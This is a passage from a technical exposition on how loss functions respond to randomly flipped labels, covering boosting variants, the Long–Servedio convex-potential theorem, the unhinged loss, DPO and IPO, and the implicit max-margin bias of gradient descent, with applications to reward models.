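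Friedman and colleagues produced a case where boosting does overfit. Their two classes overlapped so much that even the best possible rule would be wrong 25% of the time, and test error began to rise slowly after about 50 rounds. The same happened with all their versions of boosting, including LogitBoost. Such overlap is like near ties between responses, where the mistakes lie close to the boundary and a gentler left tail makes little difference.

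In another comment on the same paper, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu boosted trees on a breast cancer dataset. They found hardly any overfitting in the share of misclassified patients, but the average exponential loss on the same test patients grew strongly as the rounds went on. The growing loss need not hurt classification, because only the sign of the score counts. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's actual scores, so AdaBoost's resistance to overfitting in classification is less reassuring for reward models.

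### Giving up on examples

Freund and Schapire thought that gentler versions of AdaBoost were a step in the right direction but too small a one. Once an example has a very large negative margin, they argued, one might best treat it as an outlier and remove it. Freund's BrownBoost does this gradually. The user says in advance what share of the training examples the algorithm may get wrong, and this sets a time budget c. With s for the time remaining, an example with margin m has the weight

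$$w = e^{-(m+s)^2/c}$$

The weight function is a bell curve with its peak at m = −s. At the start s equals c, so the examples with the most weight are misclassified ones. As the remaining time s falls to zero, the peak moves to a margin of zero. With c = 1, which corresponds to a target error of about 16%, the weight of an example at −2 falls from 0.37 to 0.02 over the run, while the weight of an example at zero rises from 0.37 to 1. BrownBoost therefore focuses first on the examples it gets wrong and later gives up on those with very negative margins. If the target error is zero, the time budget becomes infinite, and BrownBoost never gives up on any example and becomes AdaBoost.

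The margin bound above depends on how many examples fall below θ, not how far below they fall, so a few examples with very low margins raise it only slightly. Freund therefore designed RobustBoost to minimise the number of examples with a normalised margin below a chosen θ. On the Long and Servedio data with 10% of labels flipped, RobustBoost's error against the true labels was 5.5% with θ at zero and 0.9% with θ at 0.2, compared with 22.6% for LogitBoost. The gap was narrower on the data where the label depended on a sum of five features, with errors of 4.3% for RobustBoost and 7.1% for LogitBoost. Freund guessed that examples with large negative margins do less harm there because they are spread more evenly and their effects partly cancel.

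In *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) tested all four algorithms. Their artificial data were of the Long and Servedio type and came in two versions. The hard examples have 11 agreeing features in the narrow version and slightly more in the wider one.

| Error against the true labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
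| Narrow, 10% flipped | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Narrow, 30% flipped | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| Wider, 10% flipped | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Wider, 30% flipped | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

LogitBoost's advantage over AdaBoost almost vanishes here. The results also depend heavily on the data, since any of the four methods would be adequate on the wider version with 10% of labels flipped.

On real data the differences were much smaller. Cheamanunkul and colleagues measured a kind of pairwise accuracy, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On the satellite images with 20% of labels flipped, it was 0.968 for AdaBoost, 0.970 for LogitBoost, 0.975 for BrownBoost and 0.972 for RobustBoost. With a quarter of the training data the gap was wider, with LogitBoost at 0.942 and RobustBoost at 0.966. They wrote that both of Freund's algorithms, BrownBoost and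 RobustBoost, beat LogitBoost significantly in every setting, but in their own results on the full satellite data without noise, LogitBoost scored higher, at 0.983 against 0.977 and 0.976. Giving up on examples seems to reduce accuracy slightly when the labels are right. McDonald and colleagues also found BrownBoost no better than LogitBoost overall, and clearly worse on one dataset, even though they had set its noise parameter to the true rate.

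That noise rate matters a great deal. With 20% of labels flipped in the narrow artificial data, Cheamanunkul and colleagues set the target error to 18%, and both algorithms got stuck, predicting 34% of the true labels incorrectly. At a target of 22%, both predicted every true label correctly. When the target is too low, the algorithm keeps trying to fit examples it should give up on. To fix this, they started the target at zero and raised it a little whenever progress stalled. The results in the table come from this version.

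People usually choose such a setting by trying several values and comparing them on held-out data. Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013), in *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, objected that this is unreliable if the held-out labels are noisy too. The objection is too strong for purely random flips. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a classifier that gets a share x of the true labels wrong will disagree with 0.2 + 0.6x of the noisy ones, so the better classifier still has the lower measured error, given enough data. Freund's figures fit this closely. AdaBoost's error is 15.6% on true labels and 29.4% on noisy ones, while RobustBoost's is 6.5% and 23.8%. The objection holds when the errors have a pattern. If the annotators of a preference dataset tend to pick the longer response without reading it, the held-out labels have the same bias, and the comparison can favour the setting that best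 reproduces it.

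## Can any convex loss withstand randomly flipped labels?

Almost no convex loss can withstand randomly flipped labels when the model is linear, meaning that it scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Long and Servedio proved that for any loss like the exponential or the logistic, however rare the random flips are, there are data on which they reduce a linear model to chance accuracy. A more flexible model can learn the right answer from the same data with the same losses, and reward models can be of either kind.

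### Ninety right labels and ten wrong ones

Suppose a reward model sees a single feature, the number of correct facts in a response, and multiplies it by a weight w to get the score. Responses with more correct facts are better, so any positive w ranks every pair correctly. In 90 pairs the better response has one more correct fact and the label is right. In the other 10 it has ten more correct facts, but the label is flipped. The margins are w for the 90 pairs and −10w for the 10, so the total loss is

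$$L(w) = 90\,\ell(w) + 10\,\ell(-10w)$$

At w = 0 the slope of this total is 90ℓ′(0) − 100ℓ′(0), or −10ℓ′(0). Any useful loss is decreasing at a margin of zero, so ℓ′(0) is negative and the total's slope is positive. If the loss is convex, the total is convex too, so it keeps rising as w increases above zero. Its lowest point therefore lies at a negative w, where the model ranks all 90 correctly labelled pairs the wrong way round.

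| Loss | Best w |
|---|---|
| Exponential | −0.010 |
| Logistic | −0.018 |
| Hinge | −0.100 |
| Squared | −0.009 |

The sign of w depends only on the summed feature differences, 90 against 100, and not on the loss's left tail. At the logistic solution the margins are −0.018 and +0.18, so every pair has a pull close to one half. The flipped pairs outweigh the others because each acts on w through a feature difference of 10.

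The sigmoid loss isn't convex, and its total is lowest on the correct side. As w grows, the total approaches 10, the loss from getting only the flipped labels "wrong". But gradient descent that starts from zero in small steps moves left, as it does with all the other losses, and settles at about −0.066. The barrier on the right is tiny. The total rises from 50 at zero to 50.11 at w = +0.066, then falls. A model that started just beyond that point would end up with the right ranking. A redescending loss can give the flipped pairs little weight only once the model already ranks them against their labels to some degree.

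This example is partly unfair because all the flips fall on the pairs with the largest feature difference. If every pair had the same 10% chance of a flip, the summed differences would on average favour the correct side by 171 to 19, and every convex loss would give the correct sign. Random flips below 50% can't reverse the ranking on average with one feature that always points the right way, but they can with two features.

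### Four pairs that defeat the logistic loss

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, defined a convex potential as a loss that is convex, has a continuous slope, never rises, slopes downward at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify. The hinge loss doesn't because it has a corner, and the squared loss doesn't because it rises after a margin of 1.

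According to the theorem, for every convex potential and every flip rate p between 0 and one half, there is a dataset where some linear classifier gets all the true labels right, but the weights that minimise the average loss under random flips get half of them wrong. The dataset can depend on the loss and the flip rate, so the theorem doesn't provide a single dataset on which every convex potential fails.

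The dataset has four points with two features each, and all four have the true label "plus". Preference pairs naturally take this form, since the true label is always plus when each point is the better response's features minus the other's. Let the first feature be accuracy and the second length, and let g be a small positive number.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
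| Large-margin pair | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | g | 5g |
| Penalizer (two copies) | g | −g |

In every pair the better response is the more accurate one, so a model that scores responses only on accuracy ranks all four pairs correctly. The pair that Long and Servedio call the "puller" draws the model towards length, and the model then misranks the two pairs they call "penalizers".

Call the weights on accuracy and length w₁ and w₂. Under random flips each pair appears with the right label in a share 1 − p of cases and with the wrong label in a share p, and the two versions pull in opposite directions. Their net pull is

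$$n(m) = (1-p)\,\text{pull}(m) - p\,\text{pull}(-m)$$

where m is the margin under the right label. For the logistic loss this is simply 1 − p − σ(m). It is positive at a margin of zero, shrinks as the margin grows and turns negative once the model is more confident than the labels justify. At the minimum, the forces on each weight cancel:

$$n_{\text{large}} + g\,n_{\text{puller}} + 2g\,n_{\text{penalizer}} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5g\,n_{\text{puller}} = 2g\,n_{\text{penalizer}}$$

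When g is tiny, the large-margin pair almost entirely determines w₁ through the first equation. If a third of the labels are flipped, that pair's logistic net pull is zero at a margin of log 2, so w₁ stays near 0.69. The other three pairs then have margins close to zero, far below the 0.69 at which their net pull would also be zero. Raising w₁ would increase their margins, but it would add too much loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin pair. Raising w₂ leaves the large-margin pair's margin unchanged. Each unit of w₂ adds 5g to the puller's margin and subtracts g from each penalizer's, so w₂ rises until the second equation holds, when the product of g and w₂ is about 0.075. As g shrinks, w₂ therefore grows without limit. Each penalizer's margin is g(w₁ − w₂), which is negative once w₂ exceeds w₁.

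At g = 0.01, the logistic weights are about 0.71 and 7.4. The same argument works for any convex potential because it relies only on the net pull starting positive, never rising with the margin, and eventually turning negative.

Sypherd and colleagues set g = 1/20, flipped a third of the labels, and searched a grid of weights to compare the logistic loss with their alpha-loss at α = 3, which has a redescending left tail. The remaining row comes from solving the two equations for the exponential loss.

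| Loss | w₁, w₂ | Large-margin pair | Puller | Penalizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.39, 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Logistic | 0.79, 1.41 | 0.79 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Alpha-loss, α = 3 | 41.59, 0 | 41.59 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The exponential and logistic solutions point in almost the same direction, and both misrank two of the four pairs. The alpha-loss ranks all four correctly because it allows the flipped copies of the large-margin pair to reach a margin of −41.59, where they have almost no influence on the weights. As with the sigmoid loss above, though, Sypherd and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find these best weights.

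### Stopping early, and keeping the weights small

Long and Servedio also proved that two common precautions fail, including early stopping. Because their boosters change one weight at a time, Long and Servedio could rotate the four points so that the first step led directly to the bad solution.

That trick doesn't carry over to gradient descent, which changes all the weights together. Its first step from zero on the four pairs is in the direction (1 + 3g, 3g), which ranks every pair correctly. A linear reward model trained this way would rank all the pairs correctly at first and misrank some later. Stopping early could therefore help the model, though it can't be relied on to help a booster.

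The other precaution is a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, fixed before seeing the data. For this case, Long and Servedio used a different dataset, with one pair at (2g, −g) and a slightly less common one at (−g, 2g). If g is small enough, the limit keeps all margins so close to zero that the loss is practically a straight line. Widening the margin of a pair the model already gets right then lowers the loss as much as correcting a pair it gets wrong. All the weight therefore goes to the first feature, and the model gets the second pair wrong, which makes up nearly half the data.

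### How much the capped pull helps

The theorem covers the exponential and logistic losses alike, which could suggest that the left tail doesn't matter. But the data needed to defeat them are not equally extreme. Solving for the point at which the penalizers' margin reaches zero gives the largest g at which each loss still gets them wrong:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
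| Exponential | never wrong | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| Logistic | never wrong | 0.0085 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Squared | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With 1% of labels flipped, the exponential loss fails once the large-margin pair's accuracy difference is 20 times that of the other pairs, while the logistic loss fails only when it is nearly 120 times as large. The logistic loss withstands more because it caps each label's pull at 1. The flipped labels are only 1% of the large-margin pair's labels, so with their pull capped they can't keep w₁ small against the other pairs unless those pairs have very small feature differences. With a third of the labels flipped, the cap makes almost no difference.

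This fits the modest advantage of LogitBoost in the boosting experiments. Long and Servedio ran their test on the 21-feature data that Freund later reused. With 10% of labels flipped, the training errors were 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. MadaBoost's loss is linear at negative margins, where its pull is exactly 1, and exponential at positive margins.

The row for the squared loss shows that a method can be "robust" and still give a wrong solution. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, called a method robust if random flips leave its accuracy on the true labels unchanged. The squared loss meets this standard for linear models because flips shrink its solution towards zero without changing the direction. On the four pairs, however, that direction is wrong even with perfect labels whenever g is below 1/12.

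### Is the model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, collected dozens of later works that cite the theorem and found that most had reduced it to the slogan that noise defeats convex losses, omitting that the result depends on the model being linear. Long and Servedio had been more careful. They noted that a different kind of booster, which combines crude rules into a branching program instead of a weighted vote, tolerates random flips. They also explained that, in their construction, a linear model must trade off many errors with small losses against a few with large losses. A model that could give every point the same low confidence would avoid this trade-off.

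If the model could set each margin separately for the same four pairs, with a third of the labels flipped, the same logistic loss would put every margin at log 2, or 0.69, and the model would rank all four pairs correctly. The earlier trouble arose because a single weight had to fit both the large-margin pair and pairs with a twentieth of its difference in accuracy.

Van Rooyen and colleagues proved more generally that if the model can represent any function, then every loss whose minimum gives the right classification on clean data also gives it under random flips. This is because the flips don't change which label is in the majority. If 80% of careful annotators would choose response A, a 10% flip rate lowers this to 74%, which is still a majority.

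Mansour and colleagues tested this on Long and Servedio's four-point data. They wrote a boosting algorithm that follows the same procedure as those in the theorem but can build several kinds of model, and ran it with four losses, including the logistic. With linear models, accuracy dropped to 50% once g was small enough, but with decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, the algorithm recovered the correct class probabilities at every flip rate they tried.

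For preference data, this demonstration is weaker than it looks. All four points are truly positive, so a decision tree succeeds without making any splits, by predicting "plus" everywhere. A linear classifier could do the same if it had a constant term, as van Rooyen and colleagues mention in a footnote. A reward model can't do this, because any constant added to both scores cancels in the margin, and "the first response is always better" is useless when the order of the responses is arbitrary. The more general result about trees does carry over. Each leaf of a tree predicts the majority label among the examples that reach it, and random flips don't overturn the majority.

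The experiments by Sypherd and colleagues are better evidence because their data include both classes. They boosted decision trees of various depths on the 21-feature data with 10% of labels flipped. With trees of depth one or two, losses with α above 1 gave better accuracy on clean test data than the convex ones. With deeper trees, all the losses did about equally well.

The two versions of the reply differ in how much they blame the loss. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure to linear models and states that "losses or algorithms are neither to blame". The 2022 version warns against blaming the model alone, and accepts that someone who needs a linear model, say because it is easy to interpret, might have to give up convexity. The 2022 reading seems better, because the failure requires both a convex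 potential and a restricted model, and changing either one removes it on these data.

Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a more flexible model needs more data. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their results don't show how well the trees would do on new examples.

### A convex loss that random flips can't mislead

There is also a way out that keeps both convexity and the linear model. Van Rooyen and colleagues dropped the requirement that the loss stay above zero and proposed the unhinged loss, which is the hinge loss without its flat part:

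$$\ell(m) = 1 - m$$

It is a straight line, so its pull is 1 at every margin. With a flip rate of p, the average loss of a pair is

$$(1-p)(1-m) + p(1+m) = 1 - (1-2p)\,m$$

Random flips only make the line less steep. A flip rate of 10% reduces the slope to 80% of its original value, and the weights that minimise the loss are the same as with clean labels. The loss has a minimum only if something limits the size of the weights, because larger margins always lower the loss.

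The unhinged loss withstands randomly flipped labels because it is symmetric, meaning that its values at m and −m always add up to the same constant. It is the only convex loss that is symmetric, up to shifting and scaling. Symmetry makes ℓ(m) equal to a constant minus ℓ(−m), so a convex ℓ must also be concave, and therefore a straight line.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, extended this uniqueness result to more than two classes and described how the unhinged loss differs from the sigmoid. The sigmoid loss tolerates flips by weakening the pull of examples the model gets wrong, in the left tail, while the unhinged loss does it by maintaining the pull of examples the model gets right, in the right tail. With 95 correct pairs and five flipped ones, the flipped pairs supply 5% of the pull under the unhinged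 loss at every margin, because the pull of the correct pairs doesn't weaken as their margins grow.

With a limit on the length of the weight vector, the solution points in the direction of the average feature difference between better and worse responses. For the four pairs, this is (1 + 3g, 3g), which ranks all of them correctly for any g. On a version of these data with a flip rate of 40%, van Rooyen and colleagues found no errors with the unhinged loss and an average error rate of 42% with the hinge loss.

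But an average can be a poor classifier. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows this with another small dataset. A quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (g, √(1 − g²)) and half at (g, −2g), and again all are truly positive. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets every example right. With g = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the third group a margin of 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, or about −0.006. The average therefore misclassifies half the examples even with no labels flipped. The method still counts as robust because flips can't make it any worse.

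The same constant pull explains both results. Under the logistic loss, the third group would pull harder than the others as soon as its margin fell behind. Under the unhinged loss, its pull stays constant, so the two groups with large feature differences determine the outcome. This may also explain why the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed DPO's weighting, which left every pair with a constant pull.

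The unhinged loss does reasonably well on ordinary data, though not always. In one of van Rooyen and colleagues' tests, its error rate was 19% with clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss. With 20% of labels flipped, its error rate was still 19%, while the hinge loss's had risen to 21%, so the unhinged loss was more accurate only when there was a lot of noise.

Other smooth convex losses can behave much like the unhinged loss when margins stay near zero, because they are nearly straight lines there. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty on the squared weights, which keeps margins near zero, drives the solution of any smooth convex potential towards the unhinged one. Margins are also small in the early steps of DPO, or in a run with a low beta. The logistic loss should then be about as tolerant of random flips as the unhinged loss, and about as likely to let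 a few pairs with large feature differences dominate.

The unhinged loss tolerates only random flips. In the example with 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones, it pushes w in the wrong direction without end.

### Which case is a reward model?

The theorem covers some reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with models that judge text about images, describes one that consists of a frozen network and a linear layer with no constant term on top. Only the linear layer is trained, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

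Such a layer is more flexible because it has thousands of features rather than two. If the feature differences of all the pairs were linearly independent, it could set each margin separately and avoid the forced choice. They can't all be independent when there are more pairs than features, so a layer with 2,048 features that learns from 20,000 pairs has to compromise between them. For the compromise to go as badly as in the theorem, the data must contain a few pairs with very large differences along a feature that matters, and many pairs with small differences that some other feature partly explains. Long and Servedio built their data to have this shape, and their proof doesn't show how common it is.

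The kind of labelling error matters at least as much. The theorem assumes that an obvious pair is as likely to have its label flipped as a difficult one, and the flipped copies of the obvious pair are what lead the model to the wrong weights. The Bradley-Terry model makes errors on obvious pairs rare. If annotators followed it and the true scores were a weighted sum of the features, the logistic loss would recover the right weights given enough data, however many labels were wrong. A linear model can go wrong when the chance of an error doesn't depend on the difference in scores, as with the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

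This limits what one can conclude from the encouraging results with fixed features. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) compared reward models built from whole language models with three-layer networks that read fixed features and have fewer than 0.6 million parameters. The small networks did as well or better when annotation quality was low, while the larger models gained more from better labels. But the annotators were simulated, and their errors depended on how close the two responses were in value, so the experiment contains few of the flips that the theorem is about. The networks also had hidden layers, so they weren't confined to weighted sums. Sun and colleagues moved further toward Mansour's reply by training some of their reward models as boosted decision trees.

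Reward models that also learn their features are at the other end. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained reward models from language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. DPO is also at this end because it trains the language model itself. A network of this size can rearrange its features so that an obvious pair and a subtle one no longer compete for the same weight, in which case Long and Servedio's construction no longer applies.

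The reply's positive result depends on having several labels for the same pair, which preference data usually lack. In the four-point dataset, correct and flipped labels occur on the same pair, so the correct ones can outweigh the flipped ones. A typical preference pair has only one label, so if it is flipped, only labels on similar pairs can outweigh it. For this to work, the network has to be flexible enough to avoid the linear model's compromise, yet still apply what it learns from one pair to similar ones. Flexibility alone isn't enough, because large networks can memorise even completely random labels.

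## What happens after the model has fitted a label?

Once a network has memorised a flipped label, the pair's margin is positive, and the right tail of the loss determines how the label affects further training. The exponential and logistic losses keep falling as the margin grows, so the label always adds some gradient towards a larger margin. The hinge and squared losses stop increasing the margin once it reaches 1.

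### One label counts as a unanimous verdict

Suppose 80% of annotators would choose response A over response B. With labels from many of them, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But most preference pairs have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of the chosen response grows, even when the label comes from one of the 20% who prefer B. Collecting three labels per pair often doesn't fix this, because all three agree 52% of the time.

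Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if the gap in reward between two responses is infinite, the model that DPO aims for gives the worse one zero probability, whatever the value of beta. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore has no effect in the limit.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses, a, b and c, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The dataset has one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. At every beta they tried, the model trained with DPO drifted towards always giving response a. Spreading the three scores further apart in the same order raises all three margins, so no label counteracts the drift. Response c lost both of its comparisons, so its probability went to zero. They expect this to be common in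 real data, where a response may appear only once and lose.

The example shows the direction of DPO training more than its usual end point. The model trained on three labels for 18,000 steps with Adam, which keeps changing the scores even after the gradient has become small.

Training a separate reward model, which DPO does not do, may offer some protection. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite even when every label agrees. Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting keeps the final language model closer to its reference model.

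### A fixed target for every pair

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to how heavily DPO rewards near-certainty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds that a response beats its rivals. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the win rate itself, so the same two increases add 0.1 and 0.009. Because a win rate can't exceed 1, the penalty in IPO still matters when every label agrees.

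For single labels, IPO amounts to a squared loss with a target margin of 1/2. (Doubling beta turns this into the squared loss with a target of 1.) The three responses can't all meet the target, because if a is 1/2 above b and b is 1/2 above c, then a is 1 above c. The best compromise has margins of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which give these probabilities:

| Beta | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
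| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

Under IPO, beta does control how far the model moves. But with a beta of 0.1 the model still ends up nearly deterministic, so IPO prevents the drift only if beta is large enough.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target pushes two responses too far apart when they are nearly tied and not far enough when one is much better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) showed that the target can also be too small to change which response the model is more likely to produce. With a beta of 0.1, the target is a log-ratio difference of 5. If the reference model's log-probability for the worse response is 8 higher than for the better one, the trained model's will still be 3 higher when the loss reaches zero.

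The same limit applies to flipped labels. IPO fits a flipped label as fully as a correct one if the model has the capacity, but the label can move the log-ratio difference by only 5 at that beta.

### All smooth losses start out like the squared loss

Tang and colleagues approximated a general loss near a margin of zero, where DPO starts, with a Taylor expansion:

$$\text{average of } \ell(m) \;\approx\; \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\cdot\text{average of } m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''(0)\cdot\text{average of } m^2$$

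The slope ℓ′(0) is negative, so the second term favours larger margins and therefore agreement with the labels. The last term penalises movement away from zero in either direction, which keeps the model near its reference. A squared loss has only these terms. For the logistic loss, the expansion is log 2 − m/2 + m²/8, which is a squared loss with its lowest point at a margin of 2. The expansion of the exponential loss has its lowest point at 1.

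DPO therefore begins much like IPO with a more distant target. The approximation is close at a margin of 1, where it gives a pull of 0.25 and the actual logistic pull is 0.27. At a margin of 2, the approximation gives zero, while the logistic pull is still 0.12.

Beyond that, Tang and colleagues argue that the right tail sets the strength of regularization. Under the exponential, logistic and Savage losses, a pair's margin keeps growing with an ever weaker pull. Under the hinge and squared losses, it stops or turns back. They conclude that the logistic loss needs a higher beta than the other two to keep the model equally close to its reference, and in their experiments the best beta did differ between losses. (They list the Savage loss among the convex ones, which is a mistake, but this has no bearing on its right tail.)

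Even a loss that stops pushing the model once it has fitted a label gives limited protection, because it restrains the model only on responses in the dataset. The penalty in RLHF applies to responses the model writes. Tang and colleagues constructed an example in which lowering the penalty on dataset responses leads to a point where the penalty on the model's own responses is still large. A model trained with IPO can meet the target on every training pair and still change its behaviour on responses that no annotator has seen.

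### Where training leads when the model fits everything

Suppose a linear reward model scores responses on two features, quality and a quirk such as an odd phrase, with weights w₁ and w₂. In 99 pairs, the label is correct and the preferred response is 1 higher in quality, so the margin is w₁. In one other pair, the label is flipped. The response labeled as preferred is 1 lower in quality but contains the quirk, so the margin is w₂ − w₁. The model fits all 100 labels whenever w₂ > w₁ > 0.

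Many weights meet that condition, and gradient descent moves toward a particular direction among them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear model can fit every label, gradient descent on the exponential or logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the loss function doesn't explicitly specify it.

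This happens because of the loss's right tail. As the weights grow, all the margins grow in proportion. Under the exponential loss, the pulls from two pairs with margins of 1 and 2 differ by a factor of 2.7. When those margins have grown to 10 and 20, the pulls differ by a factor of 22,000. Almost all of the pull then comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, known as support vectors, so further training mainly raises those margins. The logistic loss behaves the same way because its right tail is nearly identical. At a margin of 5, both losses have a pull of about 0.0067. Soudry and colleagues stress that the two losses have the same limit when the model can fit every label, but behave very differently when it can't.

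In the quality and quirk example, the maximum-margin direction makes the two margins equal, so the single flipped label gives the quirk twice the weight of quality (w₂ = 2w₁). Adding copies of the correct pair wouldn't change this, because copies don't change the smallest margin. If the better response in a new pair is 1 higher in quality, but the worse one contains the quirk at 0.6 of its original strength, the model ranks the worse response higher.

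Cutting off the right tail doesn't prevent this. Starting from zero, gradient descent on either the hinge or the squared loss ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the same ratio. These losses limit how confident the model becomes, but not which labels it fits.

The left tail affects how soon the model fits the flipped label. With small steps from zero, this happens when the correct pairs' margins reach about 4.2 under the exponential loss and about 5 under the logistic. Under the sigmoid loss, those margins would have to pass 90 first, which would take impractically many steps. Under the Savage loss, the model fits the label because the correct pairs' pull fades faster in the right tail than the flipped pair's pull does in the left, but it does so more slowly than under the logistic.

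Once the flipped pair has a positive margin, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ approaches its limit extremely slowly. Under the exponential loss, the ratio is 1.58 when the correct pairs have a margin of 10 and 1.79 when the margin is 20. Raising the margin from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10. In general, according to Soudry and colleagues, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

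Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved a similar result for boosting, where small enough steps lead to the largest normalised margins under both the exponential and logistic losses. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, noted that training with the hinge loss generally stops at a solution that depends on where it started, rather than converging to the maximum margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) showed that with large steps, the logistic loss still leads to the maximum margin, but the exponential loss can diverge. This is probably because one overshoot into negative margins produces an enormous pull under the exponential loss and a pull of at most 1 under the logistic loss.

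### From linear models to deep networks and DPO

Reward models and language models aren't linear, and the results for deep networks are weaker. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They proved that any direction the parameters settle into meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. A direction can meet those conditions without having the largest possible margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended this kind of result to networks with residual connections, which language models use, but only for the exponential loss and only after the network has fitted the training data well.

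The direction a model approaches may also depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues trained a simple linear model with Adam, and it fitted every label without approaching the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent finds. Yet *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* cites a 2021 result in which Adam favours that direction in homogeneous networks. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimiser, so the exact direction these models approach is uncertain, but a model that fits every label would still fit the flipped ones.

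Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the theory to preference data. They assumed that a given parameter change has the same effect on a pair's margin throughout training as it does at the start. Under this assumption, DPO becomes logistic regression on fixed features. If the model can fit every label, DPO's update approaches the maximum-margin direction. A small set of support pairs determines that direction.

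To see whether this happens in practice, they added up each pair's pull during training on 1,000 pairs. If every pair contributed equally, the top tenth would account for 10% of the total. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth's share grew from about 12% to 52% within three passes through the data, by which point an average pair in that group had pulled about ten times as much as an average pair outside it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share grew from 11% to 44%.

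AdaBoost's weight similarly gathered on the labels that Dietterich had flipped. But Sasaki and Sato used the datasets' own labels, so their heavily weighted pairs could be mislabeled, nearly tied, or correctly labeled but hard to learn. The theory predicts that the model will depend on these pairs in all three cases.

### Tails that fade more slowly

The maximum-margin result holds only if the loss's right tail fades fast enough. Nacson and colleagues proved that it holds for a broad family of losses whose gradients shrink faster than any inverse power of the margin m, and that it fails for polynomial tails, such as a loss that falls like 1/m.

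With a tail of 1/m, the pull falls like 1/m². Pairs with margins of 10 and 20 then differ in pull by a factor of 4, and the factor is still 4 when the margins reach 100 and 200. Pairs with larger margins never drop out, so their number continues to matter. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, derived a formula for the limiting direction. It minimises the sum of 1/m over all pairs, for weights of a fixed length. Applied to the quality and quirk example, the formula gives these ratios:

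| Weight on the quirk relative to quality | 9 correct pairs | 99 correct pairs | 999 correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or logistic loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss with a tail of 1/m | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.04 |

The model still fits the flipped label in every case, since the ratio is always above 1. But with 99 correct pairs and the polynomial tail, it relies on the quirk only as much as fitting that label requires, so it ranks the new pair with the milder quirk correctly.

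The same property matters to anyone who weights labels by how reliable they seem. Giving a pair a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which has no effect on the maximum-margin direction. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues found that if the model fits every label, such weights stop mattering in the limit under exponential tails but keep their effect under polynomial tails. On image datasets with an underrepresented group, a weighted polynomial-tailed loss beat a weighted logistic-type loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. But the weights need to be large. In their theoretical analysis with a tail of 1/m, a class that was ten times rarer needed a weight of around 1,000. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) likewise found that weights have a stronger effect when the tail fades more slowly.

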